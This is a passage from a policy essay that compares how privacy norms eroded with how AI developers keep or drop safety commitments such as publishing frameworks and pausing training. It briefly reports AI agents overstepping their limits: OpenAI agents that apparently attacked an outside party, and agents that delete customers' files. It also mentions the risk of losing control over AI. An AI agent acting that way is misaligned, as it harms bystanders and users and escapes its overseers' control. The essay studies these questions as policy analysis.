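The comparison applies to AI developers as well as users. Developers have kept some of their safety commitments and dropped others, and the table applies the six factors from the privacy cases to one of each. The leading developers still publish safety frameworks, while Anthropic abandoned its pause commitment. Here "in wide use" means that breaking the promise, or never making it, is common among developers.

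| Factor | Publishing a safety framework | Pausing without safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | Yes | Rarely |
| Bystanders | Yes | Yes |
| In wide use | No | Yes |
| Law | Yes, in California | Only in Europe, and loosely |
| Chokepoint | No | No |
| Alternative | Yes | Yes |

Visibility makes companies more likely to keep a promise to publish a safety framework than a promise to pause. Anyone can check whether a framework is on a company's website, but only insiders know whether the company trained a model it should have held back. OpenAI's agents drew attention in July partly because they had attacked someone outside the company.

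Both promises fare a little better when bystanders are affected. Hugging Face had no say in whether OpenAI tested its agents safely. Bystanders can't punish a developer by cancelling a subscription, but they can sue it or vote for rules. Privacy objections also did slightly better when a practice affected people who hadn't signed up for it.

Wide use made almost no difference to privacy objections, but it is probably a reason against a pause. A company that stops training when no rival has promised to do the same takes on all the disadvantages of stopping.

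The law supports promises to publish safety frameworks more than promises to pause. California now requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. But that can't be why companies kept the promise to publish in its early years, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all published frameworks well before the law took effect. The closest equivalent for pausing is Europe's code of practice, under which companies largely write their own criteria for unacceptable risk.

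Neither promise is backed by a chokepoint, which, along with law, most often accompanied success in the privacy cases. The European Commission can restrict the sale of a model in Europe, but a developer could still train it elsewhere. Both promises therefore lack the most useful factor, although a chokepoint would be easier to create for AI than it was for ad tracking because there are few developers.

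AI customers have alternatives, though that probably doesn't matter much for safety norms. Moving from ChatGPT to Claude is far easier than moving from WhatsApp to Signal, because users don't need their friends to move with them. But customers can leave for a more capable model as easily as for a more careful company, and having alternatives didn't help privacy objections either.

The pause promise has almost the same pattern as smart speaker recordings, which were hidden, affected bystanders, were in wide use, and had neither a law nor a chokepoint against them. In both cases a company withdrew a protection it had offered, as when Amazon removed the setting that kept recordings off its servers. One match in a table of 18 hand-picked cases is too little to base a forecast on. The table also leaves out how much a company gives up to keep each promise. A framework takes a few people's time,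 while a pause means losing months in a race. That difference alone might explain what happened to the two AI promises.

### What is different about AI

A handful of firms decide how fast AI develops, whereas thousands of publishers and advertising companies would have had to stop tracking together. By Berkowitz's count, four laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. With so few companies involved, they can watch one another, and a government can supervise them all. Safety norms are therefore less likely to erode than privacy norms were, but only if the companies or a government actually do so. Four days after the endorsements, ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported a split over a coordinated slowdown.

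**Harm from AI could be sudden and fall on people who never used the product.** Sudden harm makes safety norms more likely to erode beforehand and less likely to erode afterwards. An AI catastrophe would be what Hartzog and colleagues call a chop, a single large harm, but the steps towards it, such as a shorter test or an unread approval, are nicks, or small ones. Each step usually turns out fine, which makes the next easier to take. A visible accident reverses this, and OpenAI halted valuable work within weeks of its July incident. Because the harm could fall on non-users, customers have less reason to press for safety, but legislators have a better reason to act than they had over targeted advertisements.

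**AI developers themselves raise safety objections.** Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, accused them of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Insiders can object to what outsiders can't see, and researchers are hard to replace, so safety norms are somewhat less likely to erode. The advantage is modest because insiders also share in their company's success. Google's founders warned in a 1998 paper that search engines funded by advertising would favour advertisers over users, but Google was selling advertisements two years later.

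**Governments see a race with China.** This makes AI safety norms more likely to erode, and the privacy cases had little comparable pressure. Governments bought location data, but they rarely argued that national security required companies to track people faster. President Trump has resisted a slowdown because he thinks China would gain, and The Times of Israel reported that he blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger. Before his September meeting with Xi Jinping, experts doubted that the two would agree to slow down (Forlini, 2026, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown*). No American chokepoint can bind a Chinese developer. Voters seem less worried than the president about competing with China, though. Slightly under half of the adults polled called it highly important, compared with about eight in ten for human control of AI.

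Some AI safety errors may be irreversible. Several privacy objections succeeded late, including those to tracking across apps and to Facebook's face recognition, and still did some good, though they didn't undo every past harm. But nobody can recall a stolen model that someone has copied, and nobody could undo a loss of control over AI. Irreversibility gives cautious managers a stronger argument, which makes erosion of safety norms slightly less likely. It also makes each lapse more harmful, and late correction, which worked for several privacy norms, might come too late to help.

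### Is it a good analogy?

People who worked on or studied social media have drawn lessons for AI for several years. Vykhrest (2025), in *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*, draws on experience in TikTok's safety teams. She writes that in the years before the 2018 backlash against technology companies, platforms built for engagement without enough outside expertise and took years to cooperate, even on identifying terrorist material. She wants AI developers to build in safety from the start, publish their test failures and involve the people most likely to suffer harm. She also thinks AI leaves less time to learn, because ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. Her recommendations are sensible, but they assume that companies will keep their safety practices after adopting them. Meta's January 2025 announcement that it would end its American fact-checking programme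 shows that platform safety norms can erode too.

Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier argued in MIT Technology Review in 2024 that five features that made social media harmful could do the same to AI: advertising, surveillance, virality, lock-in and monopoly. Advertising and surveillance have since come to chatbots. The comparison is weakest so far on lock-in, because people can switch chatbots in a minute, but lock-in may grow as assistants store more of a person's history.

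Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI when it began testing advertisements, wrote in The New York Times in February 2026 about promises Facebook made in its early years and later abandoned, including the members' vote. She expected OpenAI's first advertisements to follow its stated principles but feared that later ones would not, because the revenue would give the company strong reasons to override its own rules. The new formats and measurement tools that OpenAI added in the autumn show that the business is growing, as she predicted, but not that the company has broken any of its principles.

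The same history can support the opposite lesson. In *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution* (2023), Patrick Grady and Daniel Castro of the ITIF-affiliated Center for Data Innovation applied the panic cycle to generative AI and urged policymakers not to legislate at the height of the fear. But OpenAI's incidents in 2026 make it harder to treat the fear of uncontrolled agents as a panic.

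Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a different doubt in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They don't expect competition to reduce safety everywhere, and cite self-driving cars, where Waymo prospered and less careful rivals failed. The self-driving case matches the version of the two-firm example in which customers favour the safeguard. It gives good reason to expect developers to fix agents that delete their customers' files, but much weaker reason to expect them to address dangers that fall mainly on other people.

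Another weakness of the comparison is that it relies on famous privacy disputes and on AI commitments that companies chose to publish. An unwritten habit, such as how long a laboratory tests a model before release, can disappear without anyone recording it. There are also very few independent cases on the AI side, because three companies account for most of the changes and each watches the others. Their decisions to tie their precautions to their rivals' behaviour were therefore closer to one event than to three separate ones.

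Whether an objection appears to have succeeded also depends on when it is assessed. The protest against Lotus's disc looked like a clear win in 1995, as did the one against Google Glass in 2016, and third-party cookies seemed to be on their way out of Chrome in 2021. All three judgments now look wrong. Other objections looked lost but later fared better, including those to background location tracking in 2018 and Facebook's face recognition in 2020.

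These reversals follow a pattern. The late wins came from a law or from a phone maker's rule that bound every app, while the wins that were reversed had relied on a company choosing to hold back, as Lotus and Google did. The delays that OpenAI and Anthropic imposed on themselves in 2026 also rely on companies choosing to hold back. The pattern is only visible in hindsight, and it has at least one exception. Apple gave up its photo-scanning plan without any law forcing it to and, four years later, has not revived it.
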